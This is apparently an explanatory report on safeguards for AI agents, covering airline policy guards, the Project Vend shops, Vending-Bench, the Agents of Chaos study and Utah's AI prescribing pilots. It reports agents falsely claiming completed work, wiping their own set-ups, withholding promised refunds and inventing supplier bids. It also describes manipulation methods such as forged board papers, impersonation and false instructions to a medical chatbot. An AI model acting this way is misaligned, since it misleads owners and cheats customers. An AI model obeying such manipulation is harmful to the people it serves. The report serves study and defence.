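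| Upkeep | Edit the text and test again | Update the checklist, and test again when the model changes | Revise the code when the rules, tools or database change |

A guard's effect on honest customers matters as much as its effect on dishonest ones, because a guard could stop every dishonest customer by refusing every request. Kang and colleagues at KAIST ran guards made with IBM's method on 26 airline tasks in which the agent should change a record. Sonnet 4.6 completed 50.0 per cent of these tasks in all four trials without a guard and 57.7 per cent with the checking model. With the code guards it completed only 19.2 per cent, because they blocked legitimate changes. The 2025 design let guards read the conversation, but the team reports that the guards it tested could not, which probably explains part of the drop in completed tasks.

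A translation error can also cause wrongful refusals. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but allows a change of cabin. The NOMOS guard blocked both changes because the airline uses the same tool for both. In the sample that the researchers checked, at least four refusals were of requests for a permitted upgrade.

In a separate set of security tests, Sankar and colleagues' program let the agent read records but not change them. This cut the success rate of attacks by dishonest users from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but success on honest tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. In the telecom part of those tests, where honest customers rarely need a change, the program cut successful attacks from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent without reducing success on honest tasks. A read-only agent therefore makes sense for answering questions about a phone bill, but hardly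 for rebooking flights.

Checking models avoid some of these problems but take more computation and time to run. Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard and compared it with their code. Over 250 airline conversations, PolicyGuard needed 347 extra model calls and made the average conversation 74 per cent longer, while the code took about three millionths of a second per decision. Success rates did not differ significantly when the checking model was strong. With a smaller model that a company could run on its own computers, the agent succeeded in all five trials on 16 per cent of tasks, compared with 32 per cent for the code.

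Rules written as code need more checking before they are used. When the NOMOS researchers had a language model translate the policies into code without any further checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules could not work. One retail rule required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything, which blocked the tools that identify customers. Simple automatic checks caught these faults but missed a telecom rule that the model had reversed. The policy said to make sure that a bill was overdue before asking for payment, but the rule blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. The researchers found this error by running the rules over recordings of earlier conversations, where the reversed rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. An airline could test each rule change on its own records in the same way before using it with customers.

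## Project Vend: an AI-run shop and the customers who manipulated it

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs is a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. The shop sold real goods for real money, whereas the airline tests used invented customers and bookings. Most of the shop's customers were Anthropic employees, and many of them tried to make the agent misbehave.

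### Phase one: losses and discounts

The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius and ran it on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout and email Andon Labs, whose employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and secretly acted as the wholesaler. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Its instructions were to make a profit and keep its balance above zero.

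The shop lost money, partly through ordinary business errors. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15 per six-pack, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

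Claudius also gave in to pressure. Employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let many other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of crisps and even a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

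The shop's steepest loss is harder to classify. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. In its first report, Anthropic blamed Claudius's failure to research prices, while in its second it described mischievous employees goading Claudius into the sales. Both explanations may be right, since customers didn't have to lie to Claudius to profit from its inattention to costs.

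Claudius accepted bad deals but refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, which suggests that refusing bad deals and refusing dangerous requests are different skills.

### Copied names and one-dollar prices

By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that people at each site usually tried to trick the agent several times a day. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly intervened.

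One agent announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything, including special orders, cost a dollar. It agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price and offered $50 of store credit for $1. One customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. The agent estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40. When someone asked whether the sale was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders. Andon Labs finds that such reminders often help, but a shop can't count on a well-meaning customer to provide them.

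In another case, people pretended to be Andon Labs employees. The agents could see only users' names on Slack, so someone who copied an employee's profile looked exactly like that employee. The impostors persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received one, because a person had to carry out the final step of every purchase.

### Phase two: better records, procedures and an AI boss

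A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), described a much healthier business, with another machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London. Anthropic had replaced Claudius's model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had added a customer database, an inventory that always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and payment links for collecting money before ordering. Claudius could check prices in a web browser but still could not pay for anything without a person.

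Anthropic also required Claudius to research the cost and delivery time of a newly requested product before quoting a price. Customers then got higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were more realistic. A separate agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise such as T-shirts. Another agent, Seymour Cash, became Claudius's "chief executive", setting sales targets and ruling on requests for special treatment.

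Weeks with losses became rare. Every week from October onward was profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic counts the procedures among the most effective changes and also credits the research tools, better instructions and the division of work with Clothius.

Anthropic gives Seymour, the AI chief executive, little credit and suspects that the business may have made money in spite of it. After Seymour's arrival, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the whole price rather than part of it. Seymour rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests for leniency but approved roughly 89 per cent of them.

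Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and product range over the same months and did not keep a shop running on the old setup for comparison. Employees were also growing tired of haggling, so discounts may have fallen partly because the agent faced less pressure. Separately, Andon Labs had bought a laser for engraving the tungsten cubes, which made them easier to sell at a profit.

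Anthropic added no new defences against manipulation in phase two, and employees continued to find weaknesses. While Claudius was running a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had backed a colleague's suggestion. Claudius believed this and announced that the colleague himself had been elected chief executive. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson recalls that another participant got Claudius to credit his suggestion with about 164,000 votes from Apple employees. The project's human overseers had to take back control and give it to Seymour.

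Other mistakes in phase two involved no deception. An employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Checking customers' identities would not have prevented either mistake. The shop needed a person to review unusual contracts and all job offers.

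### Three weeks at the Wall Street Journal

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic let outsiders try both versions of the shop. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a trial in the newspaper's newsroom. Joanna Stern, who wrote the story, stocked a cabinet and fridge by hand. Claudius started with $1,000. The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7, and a person had to approve each purchase. The second, installed after a week, ran on Sonnet 4.5 under Seymour's supervision and could place orders of up to $80 each without approval from a person.

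While only a few people were using the chat, Claudius refused to order a PlayStation 5 or sell cigarettes. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. After hours and more than 140 messages, one reporter persuaded it to make everything free for two hours. A second journalist falsely claimed that charging for goods broke a company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper later returned the PlayStation, which may be why its headline puts the loss at only hundreds of dollars.

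Seymour ended the giveaway when the second version started, and for a time Claudius again rejected price cuts and special requests. Then the reporter who had obtained the first giveaway presented forged company papers, according to which the board had suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius warned Seymour that the papers appeared to be fake, and Seymour asked for confirmation from one of four named journalists. But after more discussion with Claudius, Seymour accepted the papers, and everything was free again. The business was bankrupt when the trial ended after three weeks.

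### Why the supervising agent gave in

A second check helps most when it draws on information that the first one lacks. Suppose, for illustration, that Claudius accepts 30 per cent of false claims. If Seymour also accepts 30 per cent but makes its mistakes independently, only 9 per cent get past both (0.3 × 0.3). The figure could stay close to 30 per cent if Seymour sees the same evidence and tends to make the same mistakes. Claudius and Seymour ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

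Seymour also depended on Claudius for information. Axel Backlund, the other co-founder of Andon Labs, told Latent Space that Claudius would describe a customer's difficult situation and Seymour would make an exception. The two agents agreed more the longer they talked. Petersson hypothesizes that both were still helpful assistants underneath their instructions, and that long conversations with each other brought this out.

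In the newsroom, both agents initially responded well. Claudius recognised the forgery, and Seymour asked for proof. But they had no reliable record of who sat on the board or who could suspend sales, so the matter stayed open to argument. Seymour's proposed confirmation was also weak, because one of the four people it named was Rob, whose word would have proved nothing. He was apparently the same Rob Barry whose invented company rule had already made everything free.

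Supervision by chat message can fail even when nobody is lying. Backlund describes a more recent incident in which Seymour told Claudius not to buy an item, saying Seymour would handle it. Claudius had already begun the checkout and completed the purchase before reading the message. If the purchasing tool had required Seymour's approval, it would have held the order.

Andon Labs also uses AI agents as monitors. Some read short, overlapping stretches of the shop agents' messages and report obvious misbehaviour as it happens, and another model later examines longer records. Andon Labs acknowledges that the real-time monitors often see too little context to tell whether an agent's statements are true. Such monitors can alert a person to a suspicious conversation, but they can't verify a claim about who sits on a company's board.

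### What would have stopped the losses

Most of the failures called for fairly simple safeguards. Some were in place but covered only part of the problem.

| Failure | Safeguard | Was it tried? |
|---|---|---|
| Goods sold below cost or given away | A minimum price enforced by code | Apparently not: the newsroom checkout accepted prices of zero. Phase two displayed costs and set margin targets, but the agents could ignore both. |
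| $50 of store credit for $1 | A limit in code on credit | Apparently not. The agent cancelled the Happy Hour orders afterwards. |
| Impostors posing as Andon Labs staff | Roles tied to verified accounts | Not at the time. The human purchasing step prevented the loss. |
| The false election and forged board papers | A list of managers that only the shop's owner can change | Apparently not. People restored Seymour after the election. |
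| The PlayStation and other odd purchases | Approval by a person responsible for the budget | In part. A journalist approved purchases in the first version, and the second had an $80 limit per order. |

The checkout could enforce a minimum price in code, much as code blocked forbidden airline cancellations. It would reject any price below the recorded cost, whatever a customer had told the agent. But protecting prices alone is probably not enough, because refunds and credits rose when discounts fell under Seymour. The shop could also set a monthly budget for refunds and credits and send requests beyond it to a person. It would still need to pay valid refunds, such as the one for the stale sandwich, even when they make a sale unprofitable.

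Requiring human approval stopped the MacBook orders but apparently not the PlayStation purchase. Stern writes that purchases in the first version needed her approval, so she presumably allowed the PlayStation. That made sense for a journalist who wanted to see what would happen, but a shop needs an approver whose job is to protect its money.

The later $80 limit would have blocked a games console costing several hundred dollars. But it applied to each order, so twelve orders of $80 would still have used up $960 of the $1,000. It also did not protect stock already on the shelves, which Claudius could give away by changing the price. A shop therefore needs a limit on total spending and a separate control on prices.

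### How much the newsroom trial proves

Stern considered the trial a complete disaster. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, saw a list of things to fix and said earlier models would have done far worse. Anthropic concludes that the gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one "remains wide". It suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the problems, because the agents made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The Wall Street Journal reports two further explanations for the newsroom failures. Anthropic and Andon Labs said Claudius's context window may have filled up, making it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals, and Graham said the model had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic's customers use.

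These explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them separately. They also leave out that the agents had no trusted record to check the forged papers against. Anthropic wants guardrails general enough to cover unexpected behaviour without making agents useless. That is a difficult research problem, but a minimum price would solve part of it for a shop.

The journalists were far from typical customers. Anthropic had invited them to break the shop, and they had time to try. They also had no reason to fear prosecution, whereas someone who forged company papers to empty a real shop could face a fraud charge. Nobody counted the failed attempts either, so the trial provides no attack success rate and can't show how often an ordinary shop would lose its stock.

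Still, a shop that lets anyone chat with its agent can expect a few such people, as the Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville did. One may be enough to change what every customer pays, because Claudius controlled the prices for everyone. In the newsroom, one person's false claim made everything in the cabinet free for all the others, whereas a successful lie in the simulated airline affected one customer's booking.

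### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco. Its AI manager, Luna, was built with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a budget of $100,000. SFist (2026) reports that the founders told Luna to make a profit but didn't expect the shop to be lucrative. Luna manages hiring, stock and prices while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

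Luna failed to schedule any staff for opening day. It also ordered more than the shop needed, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports that the shop was losing money by September, though its employees were content. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a visit by another journalist, who found no customers and nothing useful for sale.

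In August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written the shop's policy but then forgotten it, and needed a reminder before it acted. People reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so a customer could not deprive an employee of wages just by manipulating Luna.

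These are all failures of planning, memory and commercial judgement. The shop also has so few customers that it provides little evidence of how Luna would treat a dishonest one.

### Newer agents and dishonest customers

A test before a conference in June 2026 offers somewhat better evidence. About 25 Fortune journalists tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for the event. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana and rejected a forged letter that presented a request as officially approved. Refusing dangerous goods doesn't show much progress, because Claudius had refused such items in 2025. Rejecting the letter is more encouraging, but it is a single case, and Vendo may have objected to the request itself rather than detected the forgery.

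Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. An agent should not let customers switch it off, but it must obey its owner. It therefore needs verified roles to tell them apart. Other researchers have found assistants that obeyed people who were not their owners.

The same test exposed errors that didn't involve any cheating. With dozens of requests arriving at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. If they had arrived late, a customer who had received a false confirmation could have been left without her order.

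Andon Labs' founders also see progress at the original vending machines. Backlund told Latent Space that, with the latest Sonnet model, Claudius is generally better at not quoting prices too low. He gave no figures, and better pricing may help with honest customers as much as with manipulative ones.

An agent that stands up to customers may also cheat them. Andon Labs runs a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which agents manage a vending business for a year and deal with dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Petersson and Backlund report that in one run, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund for a faulty product and never paid it. Its recorded reasoning showed that it had considered skipping the refund to save money.

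Later models have not improved steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model behaved better but earned less, and that it still took part in price-fixing. The following month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier behaviour. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive version of the simulation, while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

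The competitive simulation rewards agents for beating their rivals, and a real shop would give more balanced instructions. But a company that tells its agent to protect profits after a run of false claims could encourage the same behavior. The company's tests should include customers with genuine complaints and check that they receive their refunds.

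## Agents of Chaos: assistants that obeyed people who were not their owners

Any customer may ask a shop's agent for a refund, but only its owner should be able to tell a personal assistant to open his email. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of what happens when somebody else asks. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks making ordinary requests of six AI agents and also trying to break them.

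### Six agents with wide access

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model use messaging services, control a computer and keep notes from one conversation to the next. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a software-based computer separate from anyone's personal one, and could send email and talk to people on the group-chat service Discord.

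Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with full administrator rights, and could rewrite the files that held their own instructions. Nobody had to approve individual actions. Those instructions named the owner, but no separate program stopped an agent from working for someone else.

The paper's abstract mentions eleven case studies, while the project site lists sixteen: ten vulnerabilities and six "safety behaviors". The abstract's eleven are the ten vulnerabilities and a harmless collaboration in which Doug taught Mira to download research papers. The site adds five attempts to cause trouble that did not go as the researchers expected, and counts these and the collaboration as the six safety behaviors. One of the ten vulnerabilities involved no disobedience, because Kimi's provider had cut off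 Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects. Another case took place after the two weeks had ended.

### What the agents did for strangers

The assistants Doug and Mira ran commands, created files and transferred data for a researcher who was not their owner, although the work did nothing for their owner. Ash gave another non-owner a list of 124 emails with their senders and subjects, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that person. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number but released the email that contained it, along with a bank account number and medical details. The researchers had invented Jarvis's owner and his data. Neither Ash nor Jarvis had a safeguard to check whether the person asking had any right to read the mailbox.

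Ash also damaged its own email set-up. A researcher had emailed it a secret and wanted the message deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its whole local set-up, which its owner then had to reinstall. It reported that the secret had been deleted, but the owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's server. The project site's claim that Ash destroyed its entire mail server overstates the damage, because Ash lost only its access to the mailbox.

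In the most serious failure, someone impersonated Ash's owner. Ash compared account numbers in one channel and rejected the impostor. In another channel, it skipped that check, deleted its memory and instruction files, and gave the impostor administrative access.

Other failures wasted resources. A non-owner's messages overloaded an email server until it stopped working, and two agents kept a conversation going for about an hour because a non-owner had told them to. Limiting the storage and computing time each person can use would have contained both failures.

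### What the agents refused to do

Ash rejected more than 14 versions of an attempt to make it spread malicious instructions or drop its safety rules. It decoded a disguised message, identified it as an attempt to extract data from other agents and declined to pass it on. It also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, however the researcher justified the request. Jarvis had disclosed the contents of emails but refused to alter them, even though it shared storage with the mail program and probably could have.

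Doug and Mira both rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Their decision was right, but their method was weak, because they asked for confirmation through the Discord account that the email described as stolen. A thief in control of that account would have given the same answer. The agents also dismissed every other proof the sender offered, so an owner who really had lost his accounts could not have regained control without a recovery method agreed in advance.

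In another case, a researcher asked both agents to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira, unprompted, that the request looked like manipulation, and Mira replied that it would refuse such requests in future. The researchers found no record of this rule in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted. The site counts the episode as safe behaviour, which is generous because Mira had already obeyed a stranger.

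The assistants kept to some limits even in the cases that went badly. Under pressure from a researcher, Ash agreed to leave the Discord server but refused to delete its entire memory file. It stayed on the server after its owner intervened.

The paper presents the five attempts as failed experiments, while the site presents them as cases where the agents acted correctly. The agents did act correctly on those occasions, but a refusal doesn't show that the next attempt will fail. Several researchers failed to pass as Ash's owner before one succeeded.

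The agents were best at refusing requests that looked harmful in themselves, such as forging an email. Listing a mailbox or moving a file is ordinary work when the owner asks for it, so an agent can recognise such a request as improper only if it knows who sent it and what that person is allowed to ask for.

### Identity, authentication and authorisation

Security engineers divide this problem into identity, authentication and authorisation. Identity is the person or account a message claims to come from, authentication is checking that claim, for instance through a login, and authorisation is deciding what the person may do. Ash failed at authentication when it accepted the impostor. Doug and Mira failed at authorisation, because they obeyed a researcher who had not pretended to be their owner.

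Shapira and colleagues argue that current agents lack a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom they serve, whom else their actions affect and what they owe to each. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most recently, urgently or forcefully. The researchers also doubt that a language model can reliably authenticate instructions, because it receives an owner's orders and a stranger's text as the same kind of input. That is a good reason to have an ordinary program authenticate them instead. The program can read the sender's account number from Discord, look up that person's role and block any tool call the role does not allow.

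An assistant that an owner shares with an office might have permissions like these:

| Request | Owner | Colleague | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a message for the owner | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to a size limit |
| See when the owner is free | Yes | Yes, but not what the appointments are | No |
| Read email | Yes | Only conversations she took part in | No |
| Send email in the owner's name | Yes | Only after the owner approves the draft | No |
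| Delete files or change the agent's instructions | Yes, after confirming by a second route | No | No |

The owner has to confirm the most dangerous actions through a second channel because someone could steal his main account. For the colleague's calendar request, the program should give the model only the free times, so that it cannot reveal a medical appointment whatever she asks.

This case illustrates the principle of least privilege, which is to give an agent only the access its task needs. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, but it could remove the whole email program. If it had been given that tool and denied the power to remove the program, it could have lost one email at most.

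OpenClaw later applied the same principle to its own settings. According to OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, earlier versions listed the settings that an agent could not change. Version 2026.4.23 lists the few that an agent can change and rejects changes to any others, so a setting the developers forgot to list stays protected.

### The reply from OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, who founded OpenClaw, thinks the study tested his software in a way he never intended. In OpenClaw's blog post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* (2026), he complains that the researchers disabled the guardrails and gave the agents broad access without sandboxing (confining a program so it cannot affect the rest of a system). He also complains that they wrote as if ordinary users got the same setup. He says he built OpenClaw for one trusted person per agent. Anyone else who can message the agent shares its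 access to tools, so people who do not trust one another need separate agents with separate credentials.

The researchers concede much of this. They say in the paper that their set-up ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations, and they call it "homebrewed", though Steinberger says the researchers added the acknowledgement about guardrails only later. They defend the test by arguing that publicly deployed agents will inevitably meet people who try to break them, and that one counterexample is enough to show a vulnerability. They also say they did not mean to criticise an unfinished product.

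Steinberger's objection to treating the Discord failures as typical of a private assistant is strong. It is weaker for email, because even an assistant with one trusted owner receives messages from strangers. The messages that overloaded the server came by email, as did the false claim to be Doug and Mira's owner. The agents were also partly confined, since they ran in virtual machines that protected the researchers' own computers, though not the mailboxes and files inside the virtual machines.

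Some of the freedom the researchers gave the agents is also normal for OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model* (2026), an agent working for a single trusted operator may by default run commands without asking for approval. In May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation described a personal assistant for a single user, but by July the software also supported group chats and teams whose members trust one another. Colleagues who generally trust one another can still have good reasons to keep their email private, but by default an agent outside a sandbox can read other users' conversations on the same installation.

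The two sides disagree less about the remedy than their argument suggests. OpenClaw's documentation describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." It advises operators to decide first who may contact the agent, then where the agent may act, and to assume that people can manipulate the model. It also lists matching Discord users by name as a dangerous setting.

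The study shows that agents with wide access could obey strangers, expose private data and report work they had not done. It cannot show whether OpenClaw is less safe than its competitors, or how much the researchers' changes mattered, because they tested neither another product nor the recommended configuration. The problem is unlikely to be unique to OpenClaw. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) treats OpenClaw as typical of a broader class of agents, whose risk depends partly on how the software assigns authority. The study also does not allow a fair comparison of Kimi and Claude. Ash, which ran on Kimi, appears in half the cases, but the researchers also tested it most often.

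### How often agents give information to the wrong person

Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate a failure rate and did not record every unsuccessful attack, so nobody can calculate one from their cases. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some numbers from its benchmark, Muses-Bench, which tests 26 models that each serve several simulated users with different levels of authority.

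In one part, the model guards confidential information such as a salary database. A human resources director is allowed to see it but an engineer is not, and some users falsely claim to have permission. The privacy score measures how well the model withholds information from users who lack permission, and the utility score measures how well it serves those who have it. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

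| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing but often failed people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3 shows that a model can do fairly well at both protecting information and helping those people. Privacy also weakened as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a test with one message per user would have missed most of its leaks.

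Muses-Bench gives the model each user's role, so it tests authorisation but not whether an agent would recognise an impostor using the director's account.

Code can enforce the permissions more firmly. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) describes a system that, before the model runs, works out what each user may see. It then generates each user's reply separately, from that person's own information and whatever else the rules allow. A final program searches the reply for protected information and substitutes a refusal if it finds any. With four models on Muses-Bench, the system prevented leaks in all the access-control attacks. It also raised utility by 0.28 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it did not achieve privacy by refusing everyone.

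The final check works only if somebody has listed the protected information. Making that list is feasible for a salary database but much harder for a mailbox, where any message may contain something private. The system also takes each user's role as given, so an impostor who got past the login would receive the owner's permissions.

### False reports of completion

Ash's claim to have deleted the secret was one of several false reports in the study. Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it had stopped responding, then answered the next person who wrote. Such reports are dangerous because they give the owner no reason to check.

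Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for the same fault in 9,876 conversations from τ²-bench. Agents wrongly presented the task as complete in 45 per cent of failed airline conversations and 47 per cent of failed retail ones, or about one in ten of all conversations in those two settings. In telecom, where the simulated customer can see whether her phone works, they did so in only 3 per cent of failures. The customer's ability to check probably helped, though the telecom tasks differ in other ways.

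These figures may be somewhat too high. Advani sorted failed conversations by the wording of the agent's last message, so an agent that refunded the wrong item and truthfully reported a refund could count as making a false report. Some of the airline answer keys were also wrong. But a customer who is told only that her refund has gone through will still be misled if the money was for another item.

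Asking a second language model to judge the conversation helped little. Given one false report and one real success, the best of five judges would pick out the false report at most 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as proof of success. A simple program trained on the words in these conversations would pick out the false report 83 per cent of the time on tasks it had not seen. The judges included GPT-4o and other models that were old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

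Newer agents still make false reports, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files and say how much they had covered. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, although all of them would have fitted in its context window. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files. That share ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

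An agent can also do real work and still leave the task unfinished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran 225 tests successfully and reported "Done", but had delivered the code to the wrong place. For a refund, instead of relying on the agent's report, the shop can have an ordinary program check the payment record and send the confirmation only when the record shows the right amount for the right order.

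## Utah's AI prescribing pilots: limits on action and staged review by doctors

Two companies in Utah use AI agents to prescribe medicines. Doctronic's agent, live since December 2025, renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Nolla Health's agent has issued new prescriptions for acne since 5 October 2026. The state limits what each agent can do, and doctors review the agents' decisions, closely at first and less closely later.

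Normally only licensed people may prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce, can suspend such rules temporarily to let companies test AI products. The state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). Federal law does not technically allow AI prescribing either, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press (*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

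### From the request to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed contract, despite its title. It sets out what happens when a patient has no refills left for a drug they have taken for years, such as lisinopril for high blood pressure.

The patient opens an account and acknowledges a notice that she is dealing with an AI system and can complain to the state. An outside company checks her identity, which also stops her from collecting extra refills under several names. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and compares the name on the label with her verified identity. If it can't match them, the request ends.

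Next, Doctronic looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network with records of medicines pharmacies have dispensed. If the record shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah. This check matters most when a patient is dishonest, because the patient could alter a photograph but not the pharmacy's record.

The agent then asks the patient why she takes the drug, whether it works and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent changes in her health and any blood tests she should have had. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The drug must be on a list of 192, which excludes injections and controlled substances (drugs under special legal restrictions, such as opioids).

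The AI system hands the patient over to a doctor if the case is complicated or the information conflicts, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a Doctronic doctor. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

A patient cannot get past the drug list or the identity check by persuading the agent. The medical questions protect less well because the agent often cannot verify her answers. A patient who wants to avoid a clinic visit might deny feeling dizzy, and the agent could not detect this from pharmacy records.

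Nolla's agent has no earlier prescription to rely on. Adults who pay $4.99 a month verify their identity, consent, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Within about 15 minutes they get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, which can go to a local pharmacy. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the pilot covers mild to moderate acne and that the agent can prescribe only topical treatments. Anything else goes to Nolla's clinicians, as do patients whose weekly check-ins show too little improvement.

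Nolla's narrower limits make up for some of the missing history. The agent cannot prescribe a blood thinner, for example, though it could still mistake another skin condition for acne or prescribe a cream to someone who left an allergy out of the questionnaire.

### Unsafe text and unsafe actions

In January 2026 Mindgard, a London security firm, tested the chatbot that Doctronic offers to the public for health questions. The chatbot accepted false instructions from the researchers. It then stated a dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, that was three times the usual amount, recommended methamphetamine as a treatment and repeated false claims about vaccines, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*.

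Mindgard reported the problem to Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message on 25 January saying it was resolved. On 27 January, Mindgard wrote that the faults remained and that it planned to publish them. Its support ticket was closed again on 29 January. A company whose software prescribes drugs needs a person to read such reports.

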